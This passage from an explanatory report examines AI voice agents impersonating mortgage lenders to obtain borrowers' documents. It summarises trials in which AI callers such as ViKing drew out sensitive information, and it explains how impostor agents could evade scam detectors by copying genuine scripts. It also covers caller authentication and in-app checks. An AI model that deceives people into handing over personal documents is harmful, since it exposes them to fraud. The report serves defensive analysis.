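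People mostly disclosed harmless details, most often their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, and nobody uploaded a bank statement. These disclosures are not evidence that 90% of customers would send a passport to a friendly chatbot.

Someone who feels uneasy about a chatbot can give a false age and carry on chatting, but can't easily fake a passport. People might be more careful with documents because they have to either refuse or comply, but if they comply, the impostor gets a real document.

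The chatbots ran on open models released in 2023 and 2024. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, obtained significantly more data than the two smaller ones, and people did not rate it as less trustworthy. If the pattern continues, current models would obtain even more, but no newer trial has tested this on document requests.

### Whether listeners can hear the difference

The borrower might try to spot an impostor by listening closely to the voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell human voices from synthetic ones. They had two American men and two commercial synthetic voices read the same scam scripts, including the same "uh"s and "um"s. Twenty-two people then labelled each of the 16 resulting clips as human, AI or "unsure".

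On average, listeners got 6 of the 16 right, or 37.5%. The researchers call this worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is not the right benchmark. A fairer measure is sensitivity, which compares how often listeners said "AI" when the voice was AI with how often they said it when the voice was human. Sensitivity was close to zero, which means the two rates were nearly equal and listeners could barely tell AI voices from human ones.

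Listeners did especially badly on the four clips about a compromised bank account, and the most common answer was wrong for every one. Most listeners thought both AI readings were human, and at least half thought each human reading was AI. Many were quite sure of their answers. They took hesitation, breathing and emotion as signs of a person, although a speech system can imitate all three. They took a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine, although some of the human readers sounded that way too.

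The study is small, and its clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds. A live conversation offers more clues. After Figueiredo and colleagues revealed that ViKing's callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges, and several mentioned delays and interruptions. Some of this is surely hindsight. Newer systems have presumably removed some of these clues, so relying on them would be unwise.

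Most of ViKing's victims, by their own account, knew or suspected that the caller was an AI and gave it the information anyway. About 197 of the 240 volunteers (82%) said they had noticed they were talking to an AI, which leaves 43 who had not. Even if all 43 disclosed the sensitive item, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed it must have said they noticed. The victims had no particular reason to think that a real IT department wouldn't use an AI caller.

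### When genuine callers are AI too

A clue is useful only if it turns up more often in fraudulent calls than in genuine ones. The simplest way to measure this is to divide its rate in fraudulent calls by its rate in genuine ones. If the result is 1, the clue is useless, even if the borrower can spot it reliably.

Suppose AI makes 80% of impostor calls. The table shows how much she learns from correctly recognising whether a voice is AI or human, as lenders use AI for more of their own calls. The percentages are invented.

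| Genuine calls made by AI | How much commoner an AI voice is in impostor calls | How much commoner a human voice is in impostor calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16 times | 0.21 times |
| 80% | 1 time (no difference) | 1 time (no difference) |
| 95% | 0.84 times | 4 times |

In the first row, an AI voice is a strong warning sign. In the second, it is no help to her in spotting an impostor, even if she can always recognise an AI voice. In the third, a human voice is the warning sign instead. Impostors could then switch to AI as well, which would bring the ratio back towards 1.

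One listener in Bhatti and colleagues' study decided that a bank clip was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services". The clip used a scam script, and the AI voice seems to have made it sound more like a real bank.

Disclosure laws have the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set this requirement to start in August 2026. In the US, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent, and their messages must identify who is responsible for the call. The ruling did not itself require callers to disclose that the voice is AI.

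Rules that require AI agents to disclose that they are AI don't help people much in identifying who operates an agent, because an impostor can follow them too. A criminal's agent can easily say "This is an AI assistant calling on behalf of your lender," and that sentence makes it more convincing once genuine agents open with the same words. In theory, the rules do create one new clue. If every genuine agent discloses that it is AI, an AI that claims to be human must be breaking the law. But borrowers can use this clue only if they can hear that the voice is synthetic, and an impostor can avoid the risk by disclosing. The rules may still be worth having for other reasons, such as letting people ask for a human.

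Knowing that the caller is a machine might even lower people's guard. In *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019), an experiment with 160 people, participants booking a flight were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. The effect was stronger among those who already believed that machines handle personal data more safely than people. The study predates modern chatbots, and the effect isn't universal. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, one person refused to answer a sympathetic chatbot's question, saying "You don't need it. You're just an AI". A lender's agent could easily answer that objection, because the lender might really need the document.

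### Software that listens for scams

Software might detect signs of a scam that a busy borrower would miss. Several research systems with impressive published scores monitor phone calls live and warn the user if the conversation starts to resemble a scam.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained language models on 571 real scams in which Korean criminals posed as prosecutors. For comparison, they used an equal number of genuine conversations in which a police officer summons someone to an interview. The best model told the two apart with 98% accuracy. In one genuine example, the officer arranges an appointment and asks the person to bring ID, and one reason given for classing the conversation as legitimate is that the officer makes "no suspicious requests". The scammers ask about bank accounts and balances. A system can therefore score very well on this test by learning that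 real officials don't ask about such things, but that rule would fail with a real lender, which does ask for bank statements.

*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects scam calls from their sound instead of a transcript. It gives its first score after 10 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. In a test on 320 conversations, half of them fraudulent, a randomly chosen scam had a 99.5% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine call. Both the scammers and the genuine callers had synthetic voices, so the system can't have succeeded just by detecting AI speech. That makes it more useful than a voice detector when genuine callers may also be AI agents. However, the scams and the genuine calls must have differed in some other way, and an impostor can remove much of that difference by copying a genuine call.

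A detector that judges only the words of a call can't distinguish a lender's genuine document requests from those of an impostor who uses the same script and responds to the borrower in the same way. Both produce the same kinds of conversation, so the detector flags both at the same rate. If it mistakenly flags 1% of the genuine calls, it will catch only 1% of these impostors. If it is made sensitive enough to catch half of them, it will also flag half of the genuine calls. Heiding and Lermen similarly argue that malicious and legitimate emails can be identical in form, so their content alone can't reveal the sender's intention. They add that attackers can use the same models as the defenders and revise a message until it passes.

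The test closest to this problem used genuine conversations that begin like scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports 5 false alarms in 76 of them (6.6%). If that rate applied to the 20 genuine requests a year assumed earlier, a customer would get one or two false alarms a year, which seems tolerable. The system flagged none of the 10 genuine bank alerts in the set, but 10 is too few to be reassuring. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all genuine bank alerts would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of 10 (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). A message about suspicious account activity is also an easier case than a call in which someone asks for a passport.

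Many real impostors will not copy a genuine script. They may threaten the borrower, hurry her, or go on to ask for a passcode or a payment, and software could catch them when they do. It could also fail to, since *One Size Fits All?* (2025) lists biased training data and a tendency to miss scams among the known weaknesses of language models used for scam detection. Detection should work best against greedy or careless criminals. The most telling difference between a genuine agent and a patient criminal who wants only the documents is where the documents go, and nobody can tell from the wording of a call who controls an upload link.

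A warning also has to change what the person does. Kim and colleagues played a staged prosecutor scam to 98 people and asked how suspicious they were at each stage. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw continuous predictions of what the scammer would say next. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 without alerts, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the predictions. Suspicion was only 0.27 higher with the predictions than with the single warning at this point, and 0.10 higher at the next stage, though the researchers emphasise the advantage of continuous predictions.

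In the group without alerts, suspicion was 4.13 just before the caller asked about money and rose by more than a point when he did, so the request alone was enough to make people more suspicious. Routine genuine requests could weaken this protective reaction, which the software may depend on as much as the people do.

### What training adds

Firms often respond to phishing by training people to recognise it. The largest trials of such training, all on email, found little or no benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who fell for a simulated phishing email and then saw a training page did not become more resistant, and some results suggested that they became more susceptible. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised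 trial in which over 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Training reduced the failure rate by less than two percentage points, and having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

Training didn't seem to help people judge voices either. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, the roughly 41% of listeners who had taken part in a security awareness programme misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

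ViKing's warnings look far more effective, since disclosure fell from 77% with the weakest to 33% with the strongest. One likely reason is that the volunteers heard the warning minutes before the calls, while the workplace trials measured what people did over months of ordinary work. The warnings also made the volunteers' task simpler, because they could follow a rule about what to protect without working out whether each caller was lying.

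Of the 116 volunteers who did not give ViKing the sensitive item, 48 deflected the request without ever refusing outright. They said they weren't authorised to share it, offered to pass the caller to a colleague, or suggested emailing the company's general address. Passing the call on is risky because the colleague might be easier to fool, but these volunteers kept the information safe without having to decide whether the caller was genuine. A borrower could similarly say that she will look for the request in her lender's app, provided the lender puts its genuine requests there.

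## Authenticating the phone number and the caller's name

The borrower can't tell from a caller's voice or script who is calling, but the phone company that put the call onto the network may know whether the customer paying for it has any right to the number on her screen. Callers can often display a number that isn't theirs, which is known as spoofing. The American Bankers Association (2026), writing with mortgage lenders' and other trade groups, told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that fraudsters display the number of a bank's fraud department and then pose as its staff.

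US phone companies must pass on what they know through a system called STIR/SHAKEN. It can give the borrower evidence that the caller has a right to use a number. People easily mistake this for proof that the caller is her lender, which the system doesn't provide.

### How a phone company signs a call

The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the process. If the lender's agent phones the borrower, it works like this:

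1. The originating carrier, which puts the call onto the network, decides what it can vouch for about its customer.
2. It writes a small file called a token. The token contains the calling number, the number dialled, the time and a grade of A, B or C, called the attestation level. The carrier signs the token with its secret key.
3. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, along with the web address of the carrier's certificate. Any carriers in between pass it on.
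4. The borrower's carrier fetches the certificate, makes sure an approved authority issued it, and checks the signature. If anyone changed the number on the way, the check fails.
5. The borrower's carrier uses the result, usually with other data, to decide whether to block the call, label it as spam or show a check mark.

The token includes the time and the number dialled so that a criminal can't copy it from one call and attach it to another. But the carrier, not the lender, signs the token, and the signature doesn't cover anything the agent says, including a request for a passport.

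### What levels A, B and C say

At level A, the carrier states that it knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but has not verified that right. Level C is mainly for calls that reach the carrier from elsewhere, such as a foreign network, when the carrier has no relationship with the caller.

These are the levels a careful carrier should give to several versions of the borrower's call:

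| The call | Level |
| --- | --- |
| The lender's agent calls through the carrier that issued the lender's number | A |
| A vendor's agent shows the lender's number but calls through a different carrier | Normally B |
| An impostor shows the lender's number, and the carrier knows only who its customer is | B |
| An impostor shows a number that its own carrier issued to it | A |
| Anyone calls from abroad through a US gateway | C |

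The second and fourth rows are a problem for a lender that buys its agents from a vendor. The vendor may have full permission to show the lender's number, but the vendor's carrier didn't issue that number and may be unable to confirm the permission. The impostor in the fourth row has a right to use its own number, so if every carrier follows the rules, the impostor gets a better grade than the genuine agent.

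The overreaching and hijacked calls would get the same level as the genuine one, because they come from the same customer on the same line.

A carrier's customer may also be another phone company that resells its service. The level then describes what the carrier knows about the reseller, and there may be several more companies between the reseller and the caller.

The borrower never sees most of this information. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a phone may show a check mark for level A while it rings, show it only in the call log afterwards, or not show it at all. The FCC worries that people will take the mark to mean the call isn't a scam.

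### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software to phone companies, publishes monthly figures on signed calls. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) reports that 44.9% of calls arrived with a signature that month. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest the company has seen.

These are shares of the calls that TransNexus's customers received from other carriers, so they leave out calls that stay on one carrier's network. The January report describes "well over a hundred" such customers and the August report "hundreds", so part of the rise may come from a change in the sample. Large carriers have much higher rates. Another vendor, TNS (2025), found that 84% of calls between seven of the top US providers were signed and verified in the first half of 2025.

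The main reason for the gap is old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, and a call that crosses an older stretch of network loses its token. The borrower's carrier then can't tell whether anyone signed the call. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately route calls over old segments to hide that they signed them, but it offers no proof.

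About 45% of calls in the August data arrived unsigned. A genuine call from her lender could easily be unsigned too, so the borrower can infer almost nothing from a missing signature.

Researchers have proposed checking a number without tokens by calling it back. When a call arrives showing the lender's number, the borrower's phone or carrier automatically places a second call to that number and sends a random code. The network delivers the second call to whoever holds the number. If the lender's phone system made the first call, it can repeat the code over that call, while an impostor who only displayed the number never receives the code. This could work across old equipment, but the lender's phone system would have to take part, and it would need to know about calls that a vendor places from elsewhere in the lender's name. An impostor calling from its own number would pass this test too.

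### How far to trust level A

Carriers sometimes give level A to calls that don't qualify for it. In 2024, Lingo Telecom gave it to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC found that Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it was associated with.

A consultant to the American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls from 2025 that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large companies, including banks. More than half carried level A or B (80.2%, according to a footnote in the association's filing). This may be less serious than it sounds, because the filing combines the two levels. A carrier that assigns level B doesn't vouch for the number, so it may be telling the truth even when the call is spoofed.

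Calls from invalid numbers are better evidence because nobody can have a right to use an invalid number, so level A on such a call must be wrong. TNS told the FCC that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave it to 57%.

It is surprisingly hard to work out whether level A should reassure the borrower at all. The test used earlier for AI voices, dividing a clue's rate in fraudulent calls by its rate in genuine ones, gives a rough idea. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls carried level A. In TransNexus's data for the same month, 25.2% of all calls carried level A, which was 69% of the calls with any level. Treating all calls as a stand-in for genuine ones:

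- If Numeracle meant 48% of all illegal calls: 48 ÷ 25.2 = 1.9, which would make level A a warning sign.
- If it meant 48% of signed illegal calls: 48 ÷ 69 = 0.7, which would make it mildly reassuring.

Numeracle took its number from other sources, and the FCC asked whether it was accurate. TransNexus's August figures support the second reading. Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls at level A, 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. But many robocalls are legal, and an impostor agent that holds a real conversation may not count as a robocall in such data. On either reading, a check mark is much too weak as evidence for a borrower to send her passport.

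Stricter carriers would not solve the problem of rented numbers. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, describes callers who rent many numbers and switch between them. These callers can get level A because they have a temporary right to each number. TNS also partly blames the fall in trust in level A on SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls through ordinary mobile lines.

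### Adding a name, a logo and a reason

The borrower would learn much more from the check mark if it came with a trustworthy name. US phones have shown callers' names for decades, but mostly by looking up the number in databases that phone companies themselves describe as outdated and easy to manipulate. Rich Call Data, a newer standard, puts the name inside the signed token and can add a logo, a location and the reason for the call. Commercial services that display such details, with or without the standard, are called branded calling.

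On the borrower's phone, the genuine call might show her lender's name and logo with the words "Missing loan documents". This establishes which organisation the call is from if someone has properly checked that the caller is the lender or has the lender's permission to use its name. The attestation level still covers only the number, so it doesn't confirm either of these.

The standard makes the originating carrier responsible for vetting the name and other details, though in practice a separate company often helps. CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, runs a service called Branded Calling ID, in which a business submits its numbers to be checked against outside databases and formally declares that it has the right to use them. If the agent belongs to a vendor, someone must also confirm that the lender agreed to let the vendor call under the lender's name. The FCC has asked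 how carriers should establish that a business may use a particular name or logo, which suggests the answer is not yet settled.

Even if the vetting is honest, a criminal could register a real company whose name closely resembles the lender's, much as criminals register lookalike web addresses. The stated reason for the call is weaker evidence than the name, because a carrier can look up a company in a business register but has no obvious way to know whether the borrower's file is really missing a bank statement.

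Carriers may also have little incentive to check carefully. Numeracle argues that they are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle would benefit from a rule that moved vetting away from carriers, but the evidence on level A gives its argument some support. The National Consumer Law Center fears that displayed names would give people a false sense of security, and wants stronger safeguards before the FCC requires names to be displayed. The FCC expects a verified name to reduce confusion about what the check mark means.

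Who is right depends largely on how many impostors get through the vetting. In one of the earlier examples, a customer who got four fraudulent requests a year and complied with 10% of them lost documents 0.4 times a year. Suppose that after branded calling arrives, she becomes more suspicious of calls without a verified name and complies with only 5% of those, but she complies with 60% of fraudulent calls that do show her lender's name. If a share *s* of the impostors obtain the name, her losses are:

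4 × (0.60*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)) = 0.2 + 2.2*s*

This stays below 0.4 only if *s* is less than about 9%. With these invented numbers, vetting has to stop at least ten in eleven impostors before branded calling makes her safer. The 9% threshold would be lower if a familiar name made people more trusting than assumed here, and higher if people became more careful about calls without one.

Businesses buy branded calling mainly because it gets more of their calls answered. In a TNS survey that the FCC cites, 73% of consumers said they would answer if the phone showed the caller's name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it also gave the reason for the call. People would presumably also be more likely to answer an impostor who got through the vetting.

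### What US regulators have proposed

In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers that tell a customer's phone a call has level A to also send a verified caller name. Originating carriers would have to take reasonable steps to check the names they send. The proposal wouldn't require any carrier to display level A, and the FCC asked whether carriers might stop displaying it.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal would set rules for how carriers decide on a level. A carrier could give level A if it had issued the number to the customer itself, or if it accepted a delegate certificate, with which the company that issued the number confirms that the customer may use it. A customer's general promise to use only legitimate numbers, like the one Lingo accepted, would no longer be enough. The proposal would also bar carriers from selling higher levels or deliberately giving the wrong one.

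Delegate certificates might fix the vendor's problem. The carrier that issued the lender's number could provide one to the vendor, and the vendor's carrier could then properly give its agent level A. The FCC is confident that this would work between phone companies but is still asking whether ordinary businesses should be able to use such certificates. Even then, the certificate would show only that the vendor may use the lender's number, not that it may ask for a passport.

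The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a summary of the same proposal, lists measures against missing signatures, including a ban on routing calls in order to strip their tokens and a requirement to block unauthenticated calls. If these measures worked, a missing signature would become useful evidence in judging a call.

An impostor with its own number could still qualify for level A under the May proposal, so other FCC measures restrict access to numbers. One would let companies resell a phone number only once, which banks support, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA to FCC* (2026). *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers. The agency doesn't appear to have issued a final order on either the caller-name or the attestation proposal.

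### Australia's register for text messages

The caller in the borrower's example also offers to text her an upload link, and STIR/SHAKEN on the call doesn't cover that text. In many countries a business can send texts that show a name instead of a number, and without controls on those names, an impostor can use the lender's. The fake message may then appear in the same thread as the lender's real ones.

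Australia has responded with a central register of sender names, run by its communications regulator. An organisation must show a connection to a name before registering it. Under rules due to take effect in July 2026, texts that use an unregistered name will be labelled "Unverified". A single register makes vetting more consistent than in the US, where it is left to each of the many carriers that sign calls, and the label helps people notice when a name is unregistered.

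The register protects only the name at the top of the message. An impostor can text from an ordinary mobile number and mention the lender in the message itself. This will look natural if an agent has just told the borrower to expect a link. The register also doesn't show where the link leads.

### How people respond to warnings on the screen

*Are You Going to Answer That?*, a 2020 study by Sherman, Bowers and colleagues, tested whether on-screen warnings change which calls people answer. The researchers first reviewed ten popular Android anti-robocall apps, then asked 18 people aged 21 to 32 about warning designs in focus groups and interviews. They used the results to build five test apps: one control, two with the strongest warnings from existing apps, and two with features the focus groups had asked for.

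A spam warning reduced the number of calls people answered by up to 43%. The effect largely disappeared when the call seemed to come from a number the person knew, such as a relative's or a bank's, unless the app also authenticated the caller's identity. An impostor posing as the borrower's lender would try to show the lender's number, so a warning without authentication would do little to keep the borrower from answering. When the app authenticated callers, 15% more people also answered harmless calls from unknown numbers.

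The experiment assumed that the apps identified spam correctly and that authentication was reliable, so its results are probably close to the best such warnings can do. It also measured only whether people answered, and someone who answers a suspicious call may still refuse to send documents.

The focus groups liked check marks and found lock symbols confusing. A symbol that people readily trust is useful but risky if it verifies only the number. Participants also said they considered whether they were expecting a call, and answered unknown numbers more often when looking for a job. A borrower waiting to hear about her mortgage is in a similar position and might answer no matter what the screen shows.

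### Tracing calls and cutting off carriers

Signatures can protect the borrower even if she never sees them. Each one identifies the carrier that made it, so investigators can find the source of a fraudulent call without asking every carrier along the route. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body that sets the system's rules, says in its 2025 report that signatures have made tracing faster. It counted more than 1,900 participating providers, but concedes that the system was never meant to be a "silver bullet".

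Tracing could be quite effective because a few carriers seem to handle most of the illegal calls. The telecom company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The FCC's database of phone companies had 10,872 entries in April 2026, so cutting off well under 1% of them might stop a large share of fraud, at least until criminals found new carriers. In September the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies from the database and gave other carriers two days to start blocking all their calls.

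Knowing the source has not always led to action. According to the FCC, the company SK Teleco signed over 97% of a set of scam calls about supposed Walmart purchases that the call-blocking firm YouMail identified between May 2024 and March 2025. The National Consumer Law Center points out that other carriers repeatedly learned of this through tracing but kept carrying SK Teleco's calls. Although the signatures identified the company responsible, the FCC did not send its cease-and-desist letter until December 2025.

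STI-GA can withdraw a provider's authorisation to sign calls, but its report suggests that it does so mostly for administrative reasons. In 2025 the system's administrator revoked the authorisations of 99 providers for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing financial data. Seven more lost theirs after the FCC deleted their database entries. The report mentions no revocations for giving calls the wrong attestation level.

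Two trade groups for phone companies, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), say that the number of illegal robocalls remains high despite the wide use of STIR/SHAKEN. There might have been even more without it, and it has probably made spoofing harder. If carriers gave level A only when they should, an impostor could get it only by calling from its own number instead of the lender's. A borrower who had saved her lender's number could then notice the difference, provided the lender's agents always called from that number.

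Impostor agents may be harder to trace than ordinary robocallers. Carriers look for unusual calling patterns, and the National Consumer Law Center suggests that they monitor the average length of a customer's calls and how many numbers the customer uses. A robocaller that plays a recording to thousands of people, most of whom hang up, should stand out, but an agent that holds ten-minute conversations from a handful of numbers could look like a small call centre. Victims also have to report a call before anyone can trace it, and a borrower who thinks she has just completed her mortgage file has no reason to report it.

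## Checking a request through a separate channel

In a separate-channel check, the customer confirms a request by a route that the requester did not supply. The borrower could hang up and ring the number on her last mortgage statement, or open her lender's app. She doesn't have to judge the caller's voice or script, because even a perfect imitation of the lender can't change who answers the lender's real number or what its app displays. The ViKing volunteers who offered to reply to the company's general email address came close to doing this, even though they hadn't decided whether the caller was lying.

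### Calling back

Calling back needs no new technology. In *Is it really your bank calling?*, written for the British consumer group Which?, Cavaglieri advises people to hang up, wait five minutes, then call a number they trust or dial 159, which connects customers of most UK banks to their bank's fraud team. The wait presumably guards against the caller having kept the line open.

Criminals have responded by supplying the phone number themselves. CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026) describes texts and emails that ask customers to ring about a problem with their account. Calling feels cautious, and callers hear hold music and a menu much like the bank's own. In a case from the Australian Federal Police's *Banks don’t rush, scammers do*, a woman pressed 2 to reject a card payment she hadn't made. The person who answered gave her a mobile number, supposedly for the bank's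 fraud section. She called it and transferred A$156,000 to the scammers.

The right number on an incoming call doesn't prove that the caller is legitimate, because criminals can fake the number displayed. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute (CTSI) describes a caller who asked someone to read out the number on the back of their bank card, then rang again with that number on display, and the victim sent the money. In about 2022, Cavaglieri tried to imitate the main phone numbers of 14 British account providers and succeeded with at least one number for each of six providers. The borrower therefore has to find the number and make the call herself.

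She also has to ask the right question. Suppose an impostor calls to request two bank statements that really are missing from her file. If she asks the lender whether it needs them, it will truthfully say yes, and she may go back to the impostor's link feeling reassured. It would be safer to ask where to send them and ignore the link. Staff can confirm the call itself only if they can see what the lender's agents have been asking for.

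Commsrisk, a trade site on telecoms risk, points out that calling back is inconvenient, requires finding the right number, and may mean waiting in a queue. But an impostor's agent can offer to resolve everything in two minutes.

### Looking in the app during the call

Monzo, a British app-based bank, lets customers check a caller without hanging up. *Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, Google, 2024) explains that Monzo built both its app and its telephone system in-house, so the two can easily exchange information. When a member of staff is on the phone to a customer, the telephone system notifies the app in real time. The customer can open the app to see whether the bank is on the line. If it isn't, the app advises her to hang up and lets her report the call.

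Without an internet connection, the app warns that it can't verify the call, and Monzo recommends not talking to anyone who claims to be from the bank until the customer is back online. This is a sensible default, because a check that showed nothing when it failed would leave the customer guessing.

Monzo also promises never to call a customer without first arranging the call through its in-app chat. A lender could adopt the same rule for its agents, but it would have to give up the unannounced reminder calls that vendors are selling.

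Revolut, another app-based bank, introduced a similar feature more recently. According to Revolut's *Know when we’re on the phone with you. And when we’re not* (2025), a customer who opens the app during a call sees a neutral banner if Revolut is on the line and a red one if it isn't. Tapping the red banner leads to steps for securing the account, reporting a payment and reporting the caller's number. According to Revolut (2026), the app also detects calls made through other apps, such as messaging services. The feature is on for all iPhone customers, but Android customers have to switch it on.

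Some banks send the confirmation to the customer. In Poland, ING sends a notification during the call that leads to a screen with the employee's name, which should match the name the caller gave. An AI agent has no surname, but a lender could show something more useful there, such as the documents the agent is asking for.

Australia's Commonwealth Bank has a version called CallerCheck. CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* explains that the bank can send customers an app message both when it calls them and when they call it. Criminals working in pairs might be able to exploit this. The Australian Federal Police describe one scammer ringing the bank and posing as the victim while another rings the victim and poses as the bank. If the bank then sent its message to the real customer, the second scammer could present it as proof that the call was genuine. The customer would have to notice that the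 message was about a call she had supposedly made, not one she had received. The police don't report this happening with CallerCheck. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, avoids the ambiguity by confirming only calls that the bank or its partners start, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Banking*.

### Whether call checks reduce losses

Monzo's *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* reports that customers send the bank about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month through its call status feature. This shows that people use the feature, but not how many frauds it prevents, because someone who checks is already suspicious and might have hung up anyway.

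Suppose impostors call 1,000 customers. Of these, 300 are suspicious, and 10% of the suspicious ones would have given in without a check. The other 700 suspect nothing, and 40% of them give in. If every suspicious customer checks the app and nobody else does:

- Reports to the bank: 300
- Frauds prevented: 300 × 0.10 = 30
- Frauds that still succeed: 700 × 0.40 = 280

With these invented numbers, the bank gets 300 reports but prevents fewer than a tenth of the frauds. The real proportion could be much higher if the app helps people who are unsure, but the bank can't tell that from the number of reports.

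Revolut hasn't published figures on how the banner affects losses. It says its fraud systems saved customers more than £600 million in 2024, but that was before the banner existed.

ING comes closest to publishing the effect of such a check. ING's *Belgium launch 'check the call' fraud feature* (2025) credits the check in its Dutch app with a 43% reduction in helpdesk fraud in 2024. In helpdesk fraud, a caller poses as bank staff and persuades the customer to move money. More than 10,000 Dutch customers use the check each month. ING doesn't explain how it calculated the reduction or whether it counted cases or money. The check also became available only in April 2024, according to ING's *New Dutch functionality to unmask scammers* (2024).

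Losses from helpdesk fraud fell by about 19% across the Netherlands, from about €28 million in 2023 to €22.7 million in 2024. If ING's 43% refers to money, its customers' losses fell much more than the national total, and the check may be part of the reason. But ING could also have changed other things that year.

Dutch losses rose to €25.8 million in 2025, according to the government's Officiële bekendmakingen, but DutchNews' *Banks demand action from Meta, TikTok as fraud losses hit €26m* (2026) reports that the number of victims fell by 14% to just under 5,900. The average loss per victim therefore rose from about €3,300 to about €4,400. The banks attribute the fall in victims to lower transfer limits as well as call checks, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to the checks.

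Commonwealth Bank's numbers have the same problem. Customers' scam losses halved in the year to June 2024, and CommBank (2024) counted 3.8 million uses of CallerCheck. But the bank also introduced several other measures, and the CallerCheck total presumably includes calls in which the bank was checking the customer. All these figures concern money, and no bank appears to have published how many customers protected their documents by checking a call.

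### Putting the request in the customer's account

A lender could also put every document request in the borrower's online account and accept uploads only there. The agent could still phone, but only to tell the borrower that a request was waiting. She would open the app as usual, read what the lender wanted and why, and upload the file there. No lender appears to have published such a policy, though Monzo's rule about arranging calls in the app is similar.

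This is what each check would do for the four versions of the borrower's call:

| Check | Genuine call | Impostor call | Overreaching call | Hijacked call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling back | Lender confirms the request | Lender has no record of the call | Lender confirms the request | Lender confirms the documents, but may not hear about the link |
| Call status in the app | Lender is on the line | Lender is not on the line | Lender is on the line | Lender is on the line |
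| Request and upload in the account | Request is there | No request, or a genuine one that leads to the lender | Request is there | Request is there, and the upload goes to the lender |

Checking the call status works worst when the call is hijacked. The check correctly confirms that the lender's agent is on the line, which gives the borrower good reason to trust the outsider's link. If she uploads through her account instead, she doesn't use the link at all. The account also protects her when an impostor asks for something the lender really needs, because her documents go to the lender no matter who prompted her to send them.

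None of the checks detects when a caller asks for more documents than necessary, but a written request is easier to question than a spoken one. The borrower can read it twice, show it to someone else, and ask why a review of her monthly payment requires a passport.

This works only if the account is secure. An impostor who has her login may be able to see what she uploads, or read the list of missing documents before he calls.

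### When the customer can't use the check

A first-time applicant may not have the lender's app or an account. Usually she can check a request only by calling the lender, and she has no bank card or mortgage statement to get the number from. When she applies, the lender could create an account for her and tell her that all requests will appear there. This works only if her application went to the real lender.

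An impostor can talk existing customers out of using the check. Monzo warns of callers who blame a technical fault or claim to be from a specialist team that the call status wouldn't show. It tells customers that "the call status doesn't lie". This rule is simple, but it commits the bank to keeping the feature extremely reliable. If genuine calls sometimes appeared as fraudulent, customers would learn that such excuses could be true.

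Scammers may also persuade a customer to delete the bank's app. The Australian Federal Police describe a caller who told a business customer that malware had infected the phone and that the app needed to be deleted and reinstalled. The customer became suspicious because the hold music wasn't the bank's usual tune, and rang the bank's main number, but A$197,000 had already gone. While the app was off the phone, it couldn't have shown a call check or a warning.

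Reinstalling the app creates another risk if the caller provides the download link. The link could lead to a fake app with a green banner, a missing-document request and an upload button. The impostor would then control both the request and the seemingly separate channel the borrower uses to check it. She needs to get the app through a route she chooses herself, as she does with a phone number. CommBank also warns of scammers who ask people to install remote-access software, which may let a criminal watch her use the real app.

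A lender's own telephone system may have no record of a call made by a vendor's agent, so an app that relied only on that system would tell the borrower to hang up on a genuine agent. Nubank's check covers calls from accredited partners as well as its own. A lender that uses Kastle's agents, for instance, would need to connect its app to the vendor in a similar way and ensure that every vendor's call appeared there before the borrower looked.

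### Wrong numbers from search engines and chatbots

A borrower without the lender's number to hand will probably search for it online. This can lead her straight to a scammer.

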